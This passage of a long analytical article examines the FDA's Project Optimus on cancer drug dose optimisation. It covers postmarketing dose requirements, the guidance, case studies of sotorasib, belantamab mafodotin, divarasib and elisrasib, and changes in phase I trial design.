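The FDA was investigating doses well before Project Optimus through postmarketing requirements, which are studies a company must do after a drug's approval. Jänne, Kim and colleagues (2016) found in *Dose Finding of Small-Molecule Oncology Drugs* that eight of the 31 kinase inhibitors (a large family of targeted drugs) then on the market had come with requirements or voluntary commitments to study other doses or schedules.

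The *2023 Scientific Report* (2023) from Friends of Cancer Research, a policy and advocacy organisation in Washington, includes an analysis of all 132 new cancer drugs that the FDA approved from 2012 to 2022. It reported that the share of one type of requirement that called for a study of a lower dose rose from 14.3% in 2012–2015 to 71.4% in 2020–2022.

| Year of approval | New drugs | Requirements about dosing of any kind | Requirements about the dose or schedule itself | Of these, studies of a lower dose |
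|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2015 | 42 | 60 | 14 | 2 (14.3%) |
| 2016–2019 | 44 | 38 | 8 | 2 (25.0%) |
| 2020–2022 | 46 | 67 | 7 | 5 (71.4%) |

The 71.4% is therefore five requirements out of seven. Most of the other dosing requirements concerned matters such as liver disease, kidney disease and interactions with other drugs. Of all 67 dosing requirements in the last period, only 7% were about a lower dose.

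Zettler (2024), in *FDA Finalizes Guidance On Dose Optimization For Oncology Therapies*, gives 71.4% as the share of all dosing-related requirements, which is nearly ten times too high. Zettler's longer review from the same year says that lower-dose studies rose from 22.2% to 55.6% of requirements, but those percentages are each period's share of the nine lower-dose requirements, with two in the first period and five in the last.

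Even with the right denominator, the evidence of a rise is weak. The five recent requirements for lower-dose studies applied to four of 46 new drugs (9%), compared with four of 86 (5%) in the previous eight years, and chance could easily produce that difference. The percentage of dose or schedule requirements that called for lower-dose studies rose partly because the total number of dose or schedule requirements fell from 14 to 7. The FDA also required studies of "alternative" doses or schedules six times in 2012 to 2015, once in 2016 to 2019 and twice in 2020 to 2022. Adding these to the lower-dose studies gives totals of eight, three and seven. On this count, the FDA asked for new dose studies about as often in the last period as in the first, after a dip in between.

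Other figures show a similar pattern. If voluntary commitments are included, 14 of the 42 new cancer drugs approved from 2010 to 2015 came with a dose study, but only 15 of the 94 approved from 2016 to 2022 did. Among all cancer approvals, including new uses of older drugs, the share with such a study grew from 5.3% in 2019 to 10% in 2022, an increase that began around the time the FDA launched Project Optimus.

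The stronger argument for the programme is that the requirements worked slowly. The FDA's analysis, *Dosage Optimization in Drug Development* (2023), found 24 requirements to optimise the dosage of 21 new drugs, out of 138 approved from 2010 to 2022. Eighteen of the 24 called for randomised comparisons of doses, and 11 of those trials planned to enrol at least 200 patients. Companies had fulfilled 11 of the requirements, and eight of those led to a change in dosage, so the FDA's doubts were usually justified where a study was finished. But the median time until a company fulfilled a requirement, or the FDA released it, was six years, and patients took the original dose in the meantime.

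The FDA issued these requirements where it already had significant safety concerns, so the figure of eight out of 11 can't be applied to cancer drugs in general. Mirat Shah, Project Optimus's clinical lead, said in Pink Sheet's *Premarket Dose Optimization Precedent In Oncology Likely Not Available Yet* that the goal was to have the dose optimised by the time of approval, so a further rise in requirements would not be a sign that the programme is working.

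### From launch to final guidance

The people behind Project Optimus had worried about doses for years. Richard Pazdur, the FDA's most senior cancer regulator, and Atiqur Rahman, who later led the project with Shah, helped write Schilsky, Rosen and colleagues' brief on the problem, *Optimizing Dosing of Oncology Drugs* (2013). Pazdur has compared having the wrong dose to building a house on quicksand.

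The FDA's Oncology Center of Excellence launched Project Optimus in 2021. That year the agency also approved the lung cancer drug sotorasib, but required its maker to compare the approved dose with one a quarter the size. In October, Shah, Rahman, Marc Theoret and Pazdur made the case to doctors in *The Drug-Dosing Conundrum in Oncology*, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Chen and colleagues cite the article when they observe that many targeted drugs seldom cause acute DLTs. Their side effects tend to build up over many cycles, until patients have to interrupt treatment, reduce the dose or stop.

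According to its *Project Optimus* page, the FDA wants to make its expectations known, to meet companies well before the trials they will rely on for approval, and to develop dose-selection methods that include randomised comparisons. It published draft guidance in January 2023, took public comments until March, and issued the final version in August 2024.

The two versions are largely the same. According to Zettler, the final one gives more detail on trial design, encourages modelling more, and more strongly advises companies to talk to the FDA early. The agency dropped a sentence asking companies to enrol a broad enough population to assess doses in different subgroups, after several commenters doubted that dose-comparison trials would be large enough for that. Commenters had also asked for more on drug combinations, statistics, and newer types of drug such as antibody-drug conjugates,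 which use an antibody to carry a toxic drug to the tumour. The final version added nothing on these points, so companies have to raise them with the agency one drug at a time.

### What the FDA recommends

The FDA defines an optimized dosage as one that best balances benefit and risk, or that has the desired effect with as little toxicity as possible. "Dosage" includes the schedule as well as the amount. *Optimizing the Dosage of Human Prescription Drugs and Biological Products*, Shah's presentation on the final guidance, contrasts the traditional way of choosing a dose with the one the agency now prefers.

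| | Traditional route | Route the FDA prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of dose escalation | Find the MTD | Find a range of doses worth comparing |
| Patients at each dose | Few | More, where backfill is useful |
| Main evidence | DLTs over a short period | All side effects, drug levels, effects on the tumour |
| Next step | Test the MTD against standard treatment | Compare two or more doses, then test the chosen one against standard treatment |

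The FDA's main recommendation is to compare doses in a randomised trial. Patients with the same kind of cancer are randomly assigned to one of at least two doses, and investigators follow the groups over the same period. In ordinary dose escalation, patients who join late and receive high doses may differ from those who joined early, and randomisation removes most of that problem. The FDA adds that a company may want to hide the dose from patients and doctors, who might otherwise expect the higher one to work better.

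The comparison must be large enough to assess safety and activity against the tumour at each dose. It does not have to prove that one dose is better or that the two are equivalent. Proving either would take far more patients, but without that proof the choice between doses could be wrong. A company can also test two doses against a control group in the large trial meant to support approval. The statisticians must then account for the drug having two chances to beat the control by luck.

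Backfill means adding patients at doses already judged safe while escalation continues above them. For example, a trial that has reached its fifth dose might enrol ten more patients at the third. Under the 3+3, each lower dose might have had just three patients. The FDA says only that backfill "may be useful" for learning more about the doses before a randomised comparison.

Every protocol should also include a plan for measuring how much of the drug is in patients' blood. Two people on the same dose can have different levels, depending on their weight, liver and kidney function, diet and other medicines. If patients with low levels respond as often as patients with high levels but have fewer side effects, a lower dose is probably worth testing. This comparison can mislead, because a patient's illness can affect both the drug level and the response, which is one reason to follow it with a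 randomised trial.

For tolerability over the longer term, the FDA wants companies to compare how patients fare at each dose in several ways:

- how many receive all of their planned doses
- how many interrupt treatment, reduce the dose or stop because of side effects
- how soon the first such change comes, and how long interruptions last
- how often patients have serious side effects, including fatal ones

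The FDA also asks companies to take persistent mild symptoms seriously, such as grade 1 or 2 diarrhoea. Neither the 3+3 nor a basic CRM uses any of this to choose the dose. The FDA doesn't forbid the 3+3 or name a replacement for it in its recommendations on trial design.

### What the guidance leaves out

The recommendations do not specifically cover radioactive drugs, cell and gene therapies, viruses that attack tumours, treatments made from microbes, or cancer vaccines. They also do not specifically address drugs for children or how to choose the first dose given to humans. However, the FDA says that some of the recommendations may still apply to these treatments and to children.

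Many cancer drugs qualify for programmes that speed up development or review, but the FDA states that being in one is not a sufficient reason to apply for approval without an optimized dosage. Urgency had been the most influential justification for doing so. The agency argues that a company that plans early enough can study the dose without slowing the drug down, and that waiting until after approval exposes many more patients to a poor dose. It also warns that a dose comparison can be hard to complete once the drug is on the market. Patients who can get the approved dose from their doctor have less reason to join a trial that might give them a lower one.

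Project Optimus leaves drugs already on the market largely untouched. In *Ignore at your own risk* (The Cancer Letter, 2023), the oncologists Mark Ratain and Garth Strohbehn argue that the FDA's reasoning implies that many older drugs have labelled doses that are too high. The drugs' makers have no commercial reason to find out, because proof that half the dose works as well could halve sales. Ratain and Strohbehn want insurers and public health systems to pay for trials of lower doses. A trial in which half of the patients take less of an expensive drug can save more on the drug than it costs to run.

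### How much force does nonbinding guidance have?

The guidance is not legally binding, so a company can skip the randomised comparison without breaking any rule. The FDA says that "should" means a recommendation, and that a company may take another approach if that approach satisfies the law.

A company that chooses a dose without adequate justification takes a risk, because the FDA decides both whether its trials can proceed and whether its drug can be sold. The final guidance warns that the agency may place such a company's trial on clinical hold, which stops it from starting or continuing. The possible grounds are that patients would face an unreasonable risk, that there is too little information to judge the risk, or that the trial's design can't meet its objectives. The agency can also refuse approval if the harms at the proposed dose outweigh the benefits, or approve the drug and require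 another dose study. Ratain and Strohbehn pointed out that an effective drug could fail to win even accelerated approval because its maker had tested it only at the highest dose.

The earlier history suggests that these powers matter more than the text of the guidance. The 1994 guideline already recommended randomised trials of different doses and warned that the highest tolerated dose would not always be the best, but the FDA did little to press it on cancer drug companies. Ratain and Strohbehn note that the 2023 draft contained little new. The new guidance is harder to overlook because it is more detailed and written for cancer drugs, but a company's reason to follow it still depends on whether it expects the FDA to object.

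## How has the FDA applied Project Optimus to particular drugs?

The FDA approved sotorasib, a lung cancer drug, and belantamab mafodotin, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma, at doses it had doubts about. Their makers had chosen those doses before Project Optimus began. When the FDA had to decide, the best evidence that either drug worked came from patients on the disputed dose. Three critics have since raised similar doubts about two newer lung cancer drugs, divarasib and elisrasib, whose makers chose doses after the programme had started.

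### How sotorasib reached 960 mg

Sotorasib blocks a mutated form of KRAS, a protein that drives tumour growth and that researchers long considered impossible to target. According to Healio's *Improving dose optimization in oncology* (2021), investigators in Amgen's first trial of the drug raised the dose from 180 mg to 960 mg a day with a Bayesian logistic regression model, one of the designs in the FDA's 2026 draft, instead of the 3+3. They were looking for a dose that would cause dose-limiting toxicities (DLTs) in 20% to 33% of patients.

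The trial never found a maximum tolerated dose. *Dose Optimization in Oncology Drug Development* reports that none of the 129 patients had a dose-limiting toxicity and that higher doses did not appear to work better. Amgen took the highest planned dose, 960 mg, into its next trial. The model-based design had not helped Amgen choose a dose, because it was still designed to find the highest dose patients could tolerate.

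The higher doses also raised the level of sotorasib in patients' blood only slightly, because the body can absorb only so much of the drug at a time. *Improving the Dosing Schedules of Targeted Anticancer Agents* cites FDA data in which blood levels were similar at doses from 180 mg to 960 mg. Some patients' tumours had shrunk on as little as a fifth of the dose Amgen chose.

In May 2021 the FDA gave Amgen's drug sotorasib accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug on early evidence, such as tumour shrinkage, while it runs a trial to confirm the benefit. The approved dose was 960 mg a day, taken as eight pills. The FDA also required a randomised comparison of 960 mg with 240 mg. Amgen had until October 2022 to complete it, according to The Cancer Letter's *What's the right dose of sotorasib?* (2023).

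### What the dose comparison found

*Sotorasib (960 mg or 240 mg) once daily* (Hochmair, Vermaelen and colleagues, 2024) reported the results for 209 patients whose lung cancer had already been treated with other drugs. Patients and doctors knew which dose each patient was taking. The last two rows of the table come from *Sotorasib, the Poster Child for Project Optimus*, a commentary by Strohbehn, Lichter and Ratain, three critics of the higher dose.

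| | 960 mg | 240 mg |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 104 | 105 |
| Tumour shrank enough to count as a response | 32.7% | 24.8% |
| Tumour shrank or stayed stable | 86.5% | 81.9% |
| Median time without progression | 5.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Median survival | 13.0 months | 11.7 months |
| Diarrhoea | 39.4% | 31.7% |
| Nausea | 23.1% | 19.2% |
| Grade 3 side effects from the drug | 35.6% | 19.2% |
| Dose reduced or interrupted | 39.4% | 22.1% |

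The trial gives stronger evidence that the 960 mg dose adds harm than that it adds benefit. The response rate was about 8 percentage points higher on 960 mg, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 points lower to 20 points higher. Grade 3 side effects were about 16 points more common on 960 mg, with an interval from roughly 4 to 28.

Hochmair and colleagues say the trial was too small for formal statistical tests. If the true difference in response were 8 points, a trial would need about 500 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

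### Two readings of the same results

Amgen defended the higher dose in *LUMAKRAS® (sotorasib) Dose Comparison Study Results*, citing its higher response rate and longer median survival. It also cited a colorectal cancer trial that combined sotorasib with the drug panitumumab. Compared with standard treatment, the combination cut the risk of progression or death by 51% with sotorasib at 960 mg and by 42% at 240 mg. CancerNetwork's *Sotorasib at 960 mg Plus Panitumumab Emerges as SOC* reports 24 deaths on the higher dose and 28 on the lower after a median follow-up of about 14 months. However, the investigators had not planned to compare the two doses, and the differences could easily be due to chance.

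Strohbehn and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the lung cancer results. They want the labeled dose to be 240 mg because the higher dose did not significantly improve any measure of benefit and caused more severe side effects. They go too far when they argue that 960 mg cannot work better because it puts no more of the drug into the blood. Hochmair and colleagues found that blood levels were about 1.3 times as high on 960 mg. That is a small increase for four times the dose, but it could still produce a small benefit.

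A later meta-analysis by Aung and colleagues pooled ten studies and found a response rate of 33% in patients who started on the labelled dose of 960 mg and 26% in those who started lower. They concluded that the labelled dose brought no meaningful improvement. But only 130 patients had started on a lower dose, and most of them probably came from the same randomised trial. The meta-analysis also compared time without progression using a hazard ratio, which measures how often something happens in one group relative to another. Here a ratio below 1 favours the higher dose. The pooled estimate was 0.77, with an interval from 0.56 to 1.05, which includes 1, or no difference.

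The 960 mg dose may therefore well have a small benefit over 240 mg, but it causes severe side effects in about one more patient in six. The two sides mostly disagree about which of them has the burden of proof. Few doctors would have quadrupled the dose on these results if Amgen had launched the drug at 240 mg. But Amgen launched it at 960 mg, so the critics had to show that 240 mg was good enough, and the trial was too small for that.

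### Why 960 mg stayed on the label

Before the FDA ruled on the dose, doubts arose about sotorasib's confirmatory trial, which compared 960 mg with docetaxel, an older chemotherapy, in 345 patients. Those on sotorasib went slightly longer without progression (a median of 5.6 months against 4.5) but did not live longer (10.6 months against 11.3). FDA slides show that 23 of the 174 patients assigned to docetaxel never took it, compared with two of 171 assigned to sotorasib. The agency worried that patients and doctors had favoured the new drug, which could have biased the results. In October 2023 its advisory committee voted 10 to 2 that the progression data could not be relied on.

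That December, Amgen (2023) announced that the FDA had refused sotorasib full approval and required another confirmatory trial by February 2028. The drug stayed on the market under its accelerated approval. The FDA also concluded that Amgen had met the requirement to compare doses, and the labeled dose remained 960 mg.

Amgen called the dose "confirmed" in its headline, but its announcement does not report any FDA finding that 960 mg was better. Amgen had run the comparison the FDA required. The FDA's letter to the company is not public, so we don't know why the agency left the dose unchanged. Strohbehn and colleagues suggest that the FDA may have lacked the authority to order a new dose before full approval, which would have left it with the much harsher option of withdrawing the drug.

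### Early warnings about belantamab

Belantamab mafodotin, made by GSK, is an antibody-drug conjugate that targets myeloma cells. It also damages the cornea, the clear front of the eye, and often blurs patients' sight. The FDA had objected to its dose long before Project Optimus, as Telaraja (2025), in *FDA Introductory Comments*, and the FDA's other presenters told an advisory committee:

- In February 2018 the FDA raised significant concerns about GSK's proposed dose of 3.4 mg per kilogram every three weeks. GSK added a group on 2.5 mg to its trial.
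- In February 2019 it raised significant concerns about the doses for two planned trials of drug combinations, DREAMM-7 and DREAMM-8, and recommended studying more patients on lower doses. GSK started both trials in 2020 with doses the FDA had questioned.
- In August 2020 it gave accelerated approval to belantamab on its own, at 2.5 mg every three weeks, and required a study of lower or less frequent doses.
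- In February 2023 GSK withdrew the drug from the US market because it had failed to beat standard treatment in its confirmatory trial. The FDA's reviewers suspected that patients had tolerated the dose too poorly to get the full benefit.

For DREAMM-7, GSK relied on a small trial that had tested belantamab with the same two partner drugs, bortezomib and dexamethasone.

| Dose per kilogram | Patients | Responded | Moderate or worse corneal side effects | Treatment interrupted because of them |
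|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 mg every 3 weeks | 12 | 83% | 83% | 75% |
| 1.9 mg every 6 weeks | 12 | 50% | 67% | 58% |
| 2.5 mg every 3 weeks (chosen) | 18 | 78% | 100% | 83% |
| 2.5 mg every 6 weeks | 12 | 75% | 100% | 83% |
| 3.4 mg every 3 weeks | 16 | 69% | 100% | 94% |

The FDA described the response rates as similar across the doses. They were similar in most of the groups, but only six of the 12 patients on the lowest dose and longest interval responded. The groups were so small that the highest response rate, ten out of 12, is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 52% to 98%. The data were a good reason to test a lower dose properly, but not enough to show that it would work as well.

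### A strong drug at a doubtful dose

Both large trials succeeded on their main measure. In DREAMM-7, patients on the belantamab combination went a median of 37 months without progression, compared with 13 months for patients who took daratumumab, a standard drug, with the same other drugs. The death rate was 42% lower in the belantamab group. DREAMM-8 paired belantamab with pomalidomide and dexamethasone and cut the risk of progression or death by 48%, but its survival results were not yet conclusive.

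More than three-quarters of the patients on belantamab in each trial had a severe eye problem (grade 3 or 4). In over 60%, vision in at least one eye fell to 20/50 or worse. A person with 20/50 vision has to be within 20 feet to read what someone with normal vision can read at 50. In 11% of patients in one trial and 13% in the other, vision fell to 20/200 or worse. Vision typically stayed at 20/50 or worse for three or four weeks at a time, and only 6% to 7% of patients stopped taking the drug because of eye problems. But most had repeated problems, and by the third cycle more than half were no longer on the intended dose.

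By then GSK had also run the lower-dose study that the FDA had required in 2020. It gave belantamab alone to four groups of 40 patients. Of those given 2.5 mg every three weeks, 33% responded and 64% had moderate or worse eye problems. In the other three groups, which received lower or less frequent doses, 25% responded and 38% to 44% had such eye problems. As with sotorasib, the lower doses were clearly easier to tolerate. They may also have been slightly less effective, but the groups were too small to tell.

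### The committee's vote and the FDA's approval

On July 17, 2025, the FDA asked its advisory committee whether the benefits of each combination outweighed the risks at the proposed dose. The committee voted 5 to 3 against the DREAMM-7 combination and 7 to 1 against the DREAMM-8 combination, according to the FDA's *Summary Minutes of the Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025). Members accepted that both combinations worked, but objected to the eye damage and to what the minutes call "missed opportunities" to find a better dose. They also doubted that patients in rural areas could get the required specialist eye checks, and questioned whether the results applied to Americans, who made up less than 5% of the patients.

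Members who voted for the DREAMM-7 combination cited its effect on survival. The committee's patient representative voted for both combinations, worried that the other members were overlooking the value of a new option for an incurable disease. Friends of Cancer Research's *Insights from the July 17, 2025 Meeting* reports that patients who spoke at the meeting described the eye problems as temporary and manageable. They also valued a drug they could receive close to home, since some of the most effective newer treatments are available mainly at specialist centres.

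The committee's votes are advisory, and on October 23 the FDA (2025) approved the DREAMM-7 combination, but for a narrower group than GSK had proposed. Patients must have had at least two earlier treatments instead of one, including drugs from two standard classes. The label carries a boxed warning, the FDA's most prominent kind, about eye damage, and patients can get the drug only through a restricted safety programme. The approval does not cover the DREAMM-8 combination.

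The FDA narrowed who could take the drug but kept the dose at 2.5 mg per kilogram every three weeks. It based the decision on the 217 patients in DREAMM-7 who met the narrower criteria. Among them, the death rate was about half that of the comparison group. These patients have fewer treatments left to try, so it makes sense that they would accept more risk to their sight.

The approval was probably the right decision for those patients. Refusing it would have denied them a drug that seems to prolong life, and no trial had shown that a lower dose would prolong life as much. But the approval also weakens the FDA's warnings to other companies. GSK went ahead with doses the agency had questioned, lost the committee's vote and still won approval at the same dose. BioCentury's *Blenrep comeback underscores FDA’s case-by-case approach to cancer approvals* (2025; Blenrep is the drug's brand name)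 presents the decision as a sign that the agency is willing to approve drugs despite reasons for caution.

GSK did reduce dosing in its next trial, DREAMM-10, in which patients receive 1.9 mg per kilogram every eight weeks for the first 24 weeks and every 12 weeks after that. Over the first 24 weeks, they receive less than a third as much of the drug as they would on the approved schedule.

### Divarasib and elisrasib

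Divarasib and elisrasib block the same mutated protein as sotorasib. OncLive's *Divarasib Improves Survival and Paves Way for New SOC* (October 2026) reported on a trial that randomly assigned 338 patients to divarasib or to one of two older drugs, sotorasib and adagrasib. Patients on divarasib went a median of 9.8 months without progression, compared with 5.7 months for patients on the older drugs. They also lived longer, and Skoulidis (2026) emphasised in *Dr Skoulidis on Divarasib vs Sotorasib or Adagrasib in KRAS G12C–Mutated NSCLC* that this difference was already clear at the first planned survival analysis.

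A month before that report, when only the headline result was public, *Old Habits Die Hard* (Strohbehn, Lichter and Ratain, 2026) argued that beating older drugs doesn't show that the dose is right. The paper called for evidence that a company has chosen the lowest dose with the full effect. Divarasib's first trial gave lung cancer patients between 50 mg and 400 mg a day, and tumours responded even at 50 mg. The paper reconstructed the published chart of each patient's tumour shrinkage and found no clear link between dose and response. The developers still chose 400 mg, the highest dose, for the later trials. The first trial's published report gave blood levels for only four patients, all on 400 mg, and didn't analyse whether side effects increased with the dose.

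Strohbehn and colleagues argue that a drug with better pharmacology, such as elisrasib, can still have the wrong dose. AACR's *Next-generation KRAS G12C Inhibitor Elisrasib Elicited Promising Response Rates* (2026) reports that elisrasib shrank tumours even in some patients whose cancer had progressed on an earlier KRAS G12C inhibitor. That is good evidence of activity, but it doesn't show whether a lower dose would have done the same.

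The three authors concede that 400 mg may turn out to be the best dose of divarasib, and that both drugs entered human testing before the FDA announced Project Optimus in 2021. They still consider the drugs an early test of the programme, because the developers chose the doses and started the large trials after the announcement.

Their case against divarasib's dose is weaker than their case against sotorasib's. Sotorasib's flat blood levels gave a reason to expect that 240 mg would work about as well. Nobody has published comparable evidence for divarasib, and the groups on lower doses were too small to show that its benefit levels off. Companies also give the FDA much more data than they publish, so the agency may have seen a better justification for 400 mg than outsiders. Neither the developers nor the FDA appears to have replied in public. Publishing blood levels and side effects at each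 dose would answer much of the criticism.

### Why an approved dose is hard to change

The FDA has the most influence while a company is still planning its trials. In 2018, GSK responded to the agency's concerns by adding a lower-dose group, and 2.5 mg rather than 3.4 mg became the approved dose. A year later, the FDA recommended studying more patients on lower doses in the combination trials but let those trials go ahead without that change. By 2025, fixing the problem would have taken another large trial and several years.

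Dose selection went more smoothly for tarlatamab, Amgen's later drug for small-cell lung cancer. The drug was not yet approved, so Amgen had no existing label or sales to protect when it chose the dose. OncLive's *Dose Optimization, Evidentiary Bars, and Patient Selection Shape Trial Design* (2026) describes a phase II trial that tested 10 mg and 100 mg. Tumours responded in 40% of patients on the lower dose and 32% on the higher one, and Amgen chose 10 mg for further development.

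The FDA has fewer options once a drug is on the market. KFF Health News' *Amgen Plows Ahead With Costly, Highly Toxic Cancer Dosing Despite FDA Challenge* quotes Ratain's complaint that a gap in the agency's authority leaves patients on excessive doses. The FDA can threaten to withdraw a drug, but the company knows that withdrawal would hurt the patients the agency is trying to protect.

Amgen also has a strong financial reason to keep a high dose. It charges more than $20,000 for a month of sotorasib at 960 mg, so it would lose about $180,000 a year in sales for each patient who moved to 240 mg. KFF Health News also found that before the FDA approved sotorasib, Amgen had filed a provisional patent application covering the 240 mg dose. Amgen had therefore considered the lower dose, though companies often seek patents on alternatives they don't expect to use.

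Insurers and doctors tend to follow the label. Ratain asked Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, to base its payments for sotorasib on a dose of 240 mg a day. Medicare's administrators said they would do so only if the FDA changed the approved dose. Doctors may legally prescribe less than the labeled dose. Most are wary of doing so, but lung cancer specialists at Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, start patients on a lower dose of sotorasib.

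Good evidence for a lower dose may not change a drug's label if the company doesn't want it changed. In 2018, Ratain and other researchers used their institutions' money to test abiraterone, a prostate cancer drug. They found that one 250 mg pill with food worked as well as the labelled dose of four pills on an empty stomach. An influential set of US treatment guidelines added the lower dose, but Johnson & Johnson had not changed the label when KFF Health News reported on the case.

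For many drugs, though, nobody has good evidence about a lower dose, and getting it is expensive. The trial faces the recruitment problem that the FDA warns about, and it also has to be very large. Suppose that a third of patients respond to a drug at either dose. Showing with reasonable confidence that the lower dose reduces the response rate by no more than 5 percentage points would take well over 1,000 patients per group, more than ten times as many as in the sotorasib comparison.

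Labels do sometimes change after dose studies that the FDA requires, as those of cabazitaxel and ceritinib did. The agency's next clear opportunity to change sotorasib's label will come when Amgen applies again for full approval, perhaps in 2028. By then the drug will have been on sale at 960 mg for about seven years.

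## Have trial designs changed since 2021, and what has the change cost?

The makers of sotorasib and belantamab chose their doses before Project Optimus began, so those cases can't show how companies plan trials now. In one large American research network, well under half of newer protocols use the 3+3, and more trials include a plan for comparing doses than before. Critics predicted that the change would slow development and put more patients on drugs that don't work, but nobody appears to have measured either effect.

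### What the new protocols contain

In *Impact of Food and Drug Administration Project Optimus Guidance* (2025), Bhamidipati, Jones and colleagues reviewed 367 phase I cancer protocols from 2021 to 2024, drawn from the Sarah Cannon Research Institute's network. According to Targeted Oncology's *A Review of Early-Phase Trial Design in the Era of Project Optimus* (2025), the review looked at how each trial raised the dose, whether the trial then tested two or three doses in larger groups, and whether it assigned patients to those doses at random. Riviere and colleagues report that 40% of the protocols used the 3+3 and 32% used BOIN, and that use of the 3+3 fell over the period while use of BOIN rose.

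Vivek Subbiah, the last-named author, wrote in a post reproduced in OncoDaily's *Vivek Subbiah* that Bayesian designs, which include BOIN, rose from 48% to 75%. The 3+3 isn't Bayesian, so if those are the shares for 2021 and 2024, it was used in at most 52% of protocols in the first year and at most 25% in the last. With about 92 protocols a year, the 95% interval for the increase of 27 percentage points runs from about 13 to 41, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance.

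Estimates of how many trials include a dose-optimization plan are hard to reconcile. Subbiah's post gives the share as 30%. In Targeted Oncology's *FDA's Project Optimus Drives Increased Dose Optimization in Early Trials* (2025), Bhamidipati says that fewer than 20% of protocols mentioned dose optimization in 2021, and that the "vast majority" had a plan in 2024.

Both can be right if 30% is the share across all four years, but only just. If each year had the same number of protocols, with plans in 15% of them in 2021 and 75% in 2024, the two years in between would have to average 15%, so the whole rise would have come in the final year. The two researchers may also have counted different things. For example, one may have counted any mention of dose optimization, and the other only definite plans to compare doses. Plans clearly became more common, but "vast majority" is a loose phrase from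 a video interview, and the true share in 2024 could be much lower than it suggests. Bhamidipati says backfill also became more common.

The move to BOIN and the spread of dose-optimization plans are separate changes, since standard BOIN is still designed only to find the maximum tolerated dose (MTD). A team can keep the 3+3 and still do much of what the FDA wants by backfilling the lower doses and then randomising patients between two of them.

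### Why published trials look so different

Li and colleagues found that 74% of trials published from 2020 to 2022 used the 3+3. Much of the gap probably comes from the several-year delay between protocol and publication.

The delay can't be the only reason. An earlier review of 58 cancer protocols published between 2017 and 2023 found model-based and model-assisted designs in only 19%. Those years overlap with the Sarah Cannon study, so reading protocols instead of journal articles isn't enough to make the 3+3 look rare. Industry sponsorship doesn't explain much on its own either. All of the Sarah Cannon protocols came from companies, but in Li and colleagues' count, companies used the 3+3 about as often as universities did.

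The network itself may be unrepresentative. A company that brings its trial to a large American research network probably hopes to sell the drug in the United States and so expects to defend its dose to the FDA. It may also have more experienced statisticians than the average sponsor. Bayesian trials are heavily clustered, so a count from one institution can be far from the average. *Use of Bayesian approaches in oncology clinical trials* counted 640 of them across all phases, of which a single hospital centre had sponsored 212, slightly more than the whole of industry (200).

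Sponsors in the Sarah Cannon network have moved quickly away from the 3+3 since 2021. But the network's figures don't give a good estimate of how often university hospitals in Europe or Asia use it today, and the share there could easily be above 40%.

### How much of this did the FDA cause?

Almost half of the network's protocols already used a Bayesian design in 2021. Sponsors must have planned many of those trials before Project Optimus started, so they had other reasons for choosing the design.

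The later growth of BOIN is harder to attribute to one cause. It followed the FDA's fit-for-purpose determination of December 2021, but Riviere and colleagues warn that nobody can separate the determination's effect from the effect of easy-to-use software. Wider use also encourages further use, because a company that has seen other BOIN protocols accepted has less reason to worry about submitting its own. *A seamless dose-optimization design for monotherapy and combination therapy* (2026) describes BOIN and its extensions as common in submissions to regulators. The Project Optimus guidance contains no instruction to replace the 3+3.

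The FDA is much more likely to have caused the rise in dose-optimization plans. It asked for them, few trials had them at the start, and companies have little commercial reason to pay for a dose comparison that no regulator wants. *Regulatory challenges and current policy for cardiotoxicity detection in oncology drug development* attributes the rise to the final guidance of August 2024, but that guidance appeared when only four months of the study period remained, and a protocol takes months to write. The January 2023 draft, private meetings between companies and the agency, and the public example of sotorasib are more likely causes. The article also wrongly describes randomised dose studies as mandatory.

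A firmer answer would need a comparison group, such as protocols for drugs that nobody intended to submit to the FDA. Cancer drugs also changed over these years. A company with an antibody-drug conjugate or a targeted drug had scientific reasons to test doses below the MTD, regardless of what the FDA wanted.

The count also covers only plans in protocols, so it doesn't measure how many companies went on to compare doses properly, or how many chose a better dose as a result. Riviere and colleagues call for a study of how the FDA has judged the evidence companies submit, which would come closer to showing this.

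### Patients on drugs that fail

The sharpest criticism came from another part of the US government. Jeffrey Moscow, who headed the investigational drug branch at the National Cancer Institute, wrote to the FDA about its 2023 draft guidance. *NCI official raises concerns about FDA's cancer drug dose optimization guidance* (Al-Faruque, 2023) reports his main point, that most drugs in phase I never turn out to help patients. If every trial enrols extra people at several doses before anyone knows whether the drug works, most of those people will suffer side effects to optimize the dose of a drug that will never help patients.

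Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that 100 drugs enter phase I, ten eventually win approval, and a dose comparison takes 30 extra patients per drug. Comparing doses for all 100 drugs would take 3,000 extra patients, 2,700 of whom would receive a drug that will fail. If companies compared doses only for the 30 drugs that show clear activity, and these included all ten successes, they would need 900 extra patients, 600 of whom would receive a drug that will fail.

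Comparing doses only after a drug shows activity removes most of the waste, and some supporters of the programme expected companies to do this. In The Cancer Letter, Ratain and Strohbehn wrote that randomised dose comparisons would presumably be limited to drugs with clear signs of efficacy in phase I. Moscow would wait a little longer, until phase II, and ask for clear evidence of both efficacy and tolerability. The two sides are closer than their tone suggests, since they disagree about how much activity a drug must show before its dose is worth studying.

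Moscow also thinks the FDA exaggerates the problem, because most drugs that reach the market are tolerable at their phase III dose. This may be true, but the minority with too high a dose could be enough to justify the effort. If one of the ten approved drugs went to 5,000 patients a year at an excessive dose, 30,000 people would take it in the six years that companies typically needed to resolve the FDA's past dose requirements. The two harms aren't equivalent, since patients on an approved drug at least get its benefit. But so many more patients take an approved drug than join its phase I trial that a modest improvement for the later patients could outweigh a good deal of waste in phase I.

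*US FDA's Dose Optimization Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments of Oncology Approvals* notes that companies also warned the FDA of the opposite risk, that people with a fatal disease could be given a dose too low to work. Randomisation makes this more troubling, because neither patient nor doctor picks the dose. Zettler describes interim analyses with stopping rules as a partial remedy, since they let investigators drop a dose that is clearly failing. But with 30 patients per dose, most will have enrolled before the failure is clear.

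Moscow has good grounds to complain that the draft had no clear criteria for tolerability. The final guidance lists many things to measure but sets no threshold for any of them, and statisticians have done little to make up for this. Of the 491 new designs that Riviere and colleagues examined, 199 use the drug's effect on the cancer as well as its toxicity to choose the dose. Only 23 use drug levels in the blood, and only four use patients' own reports of how they feel. This is partly because blood results and questionnaires often aren't ready when the team has to choose the next dose.

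### Time, money and small companies

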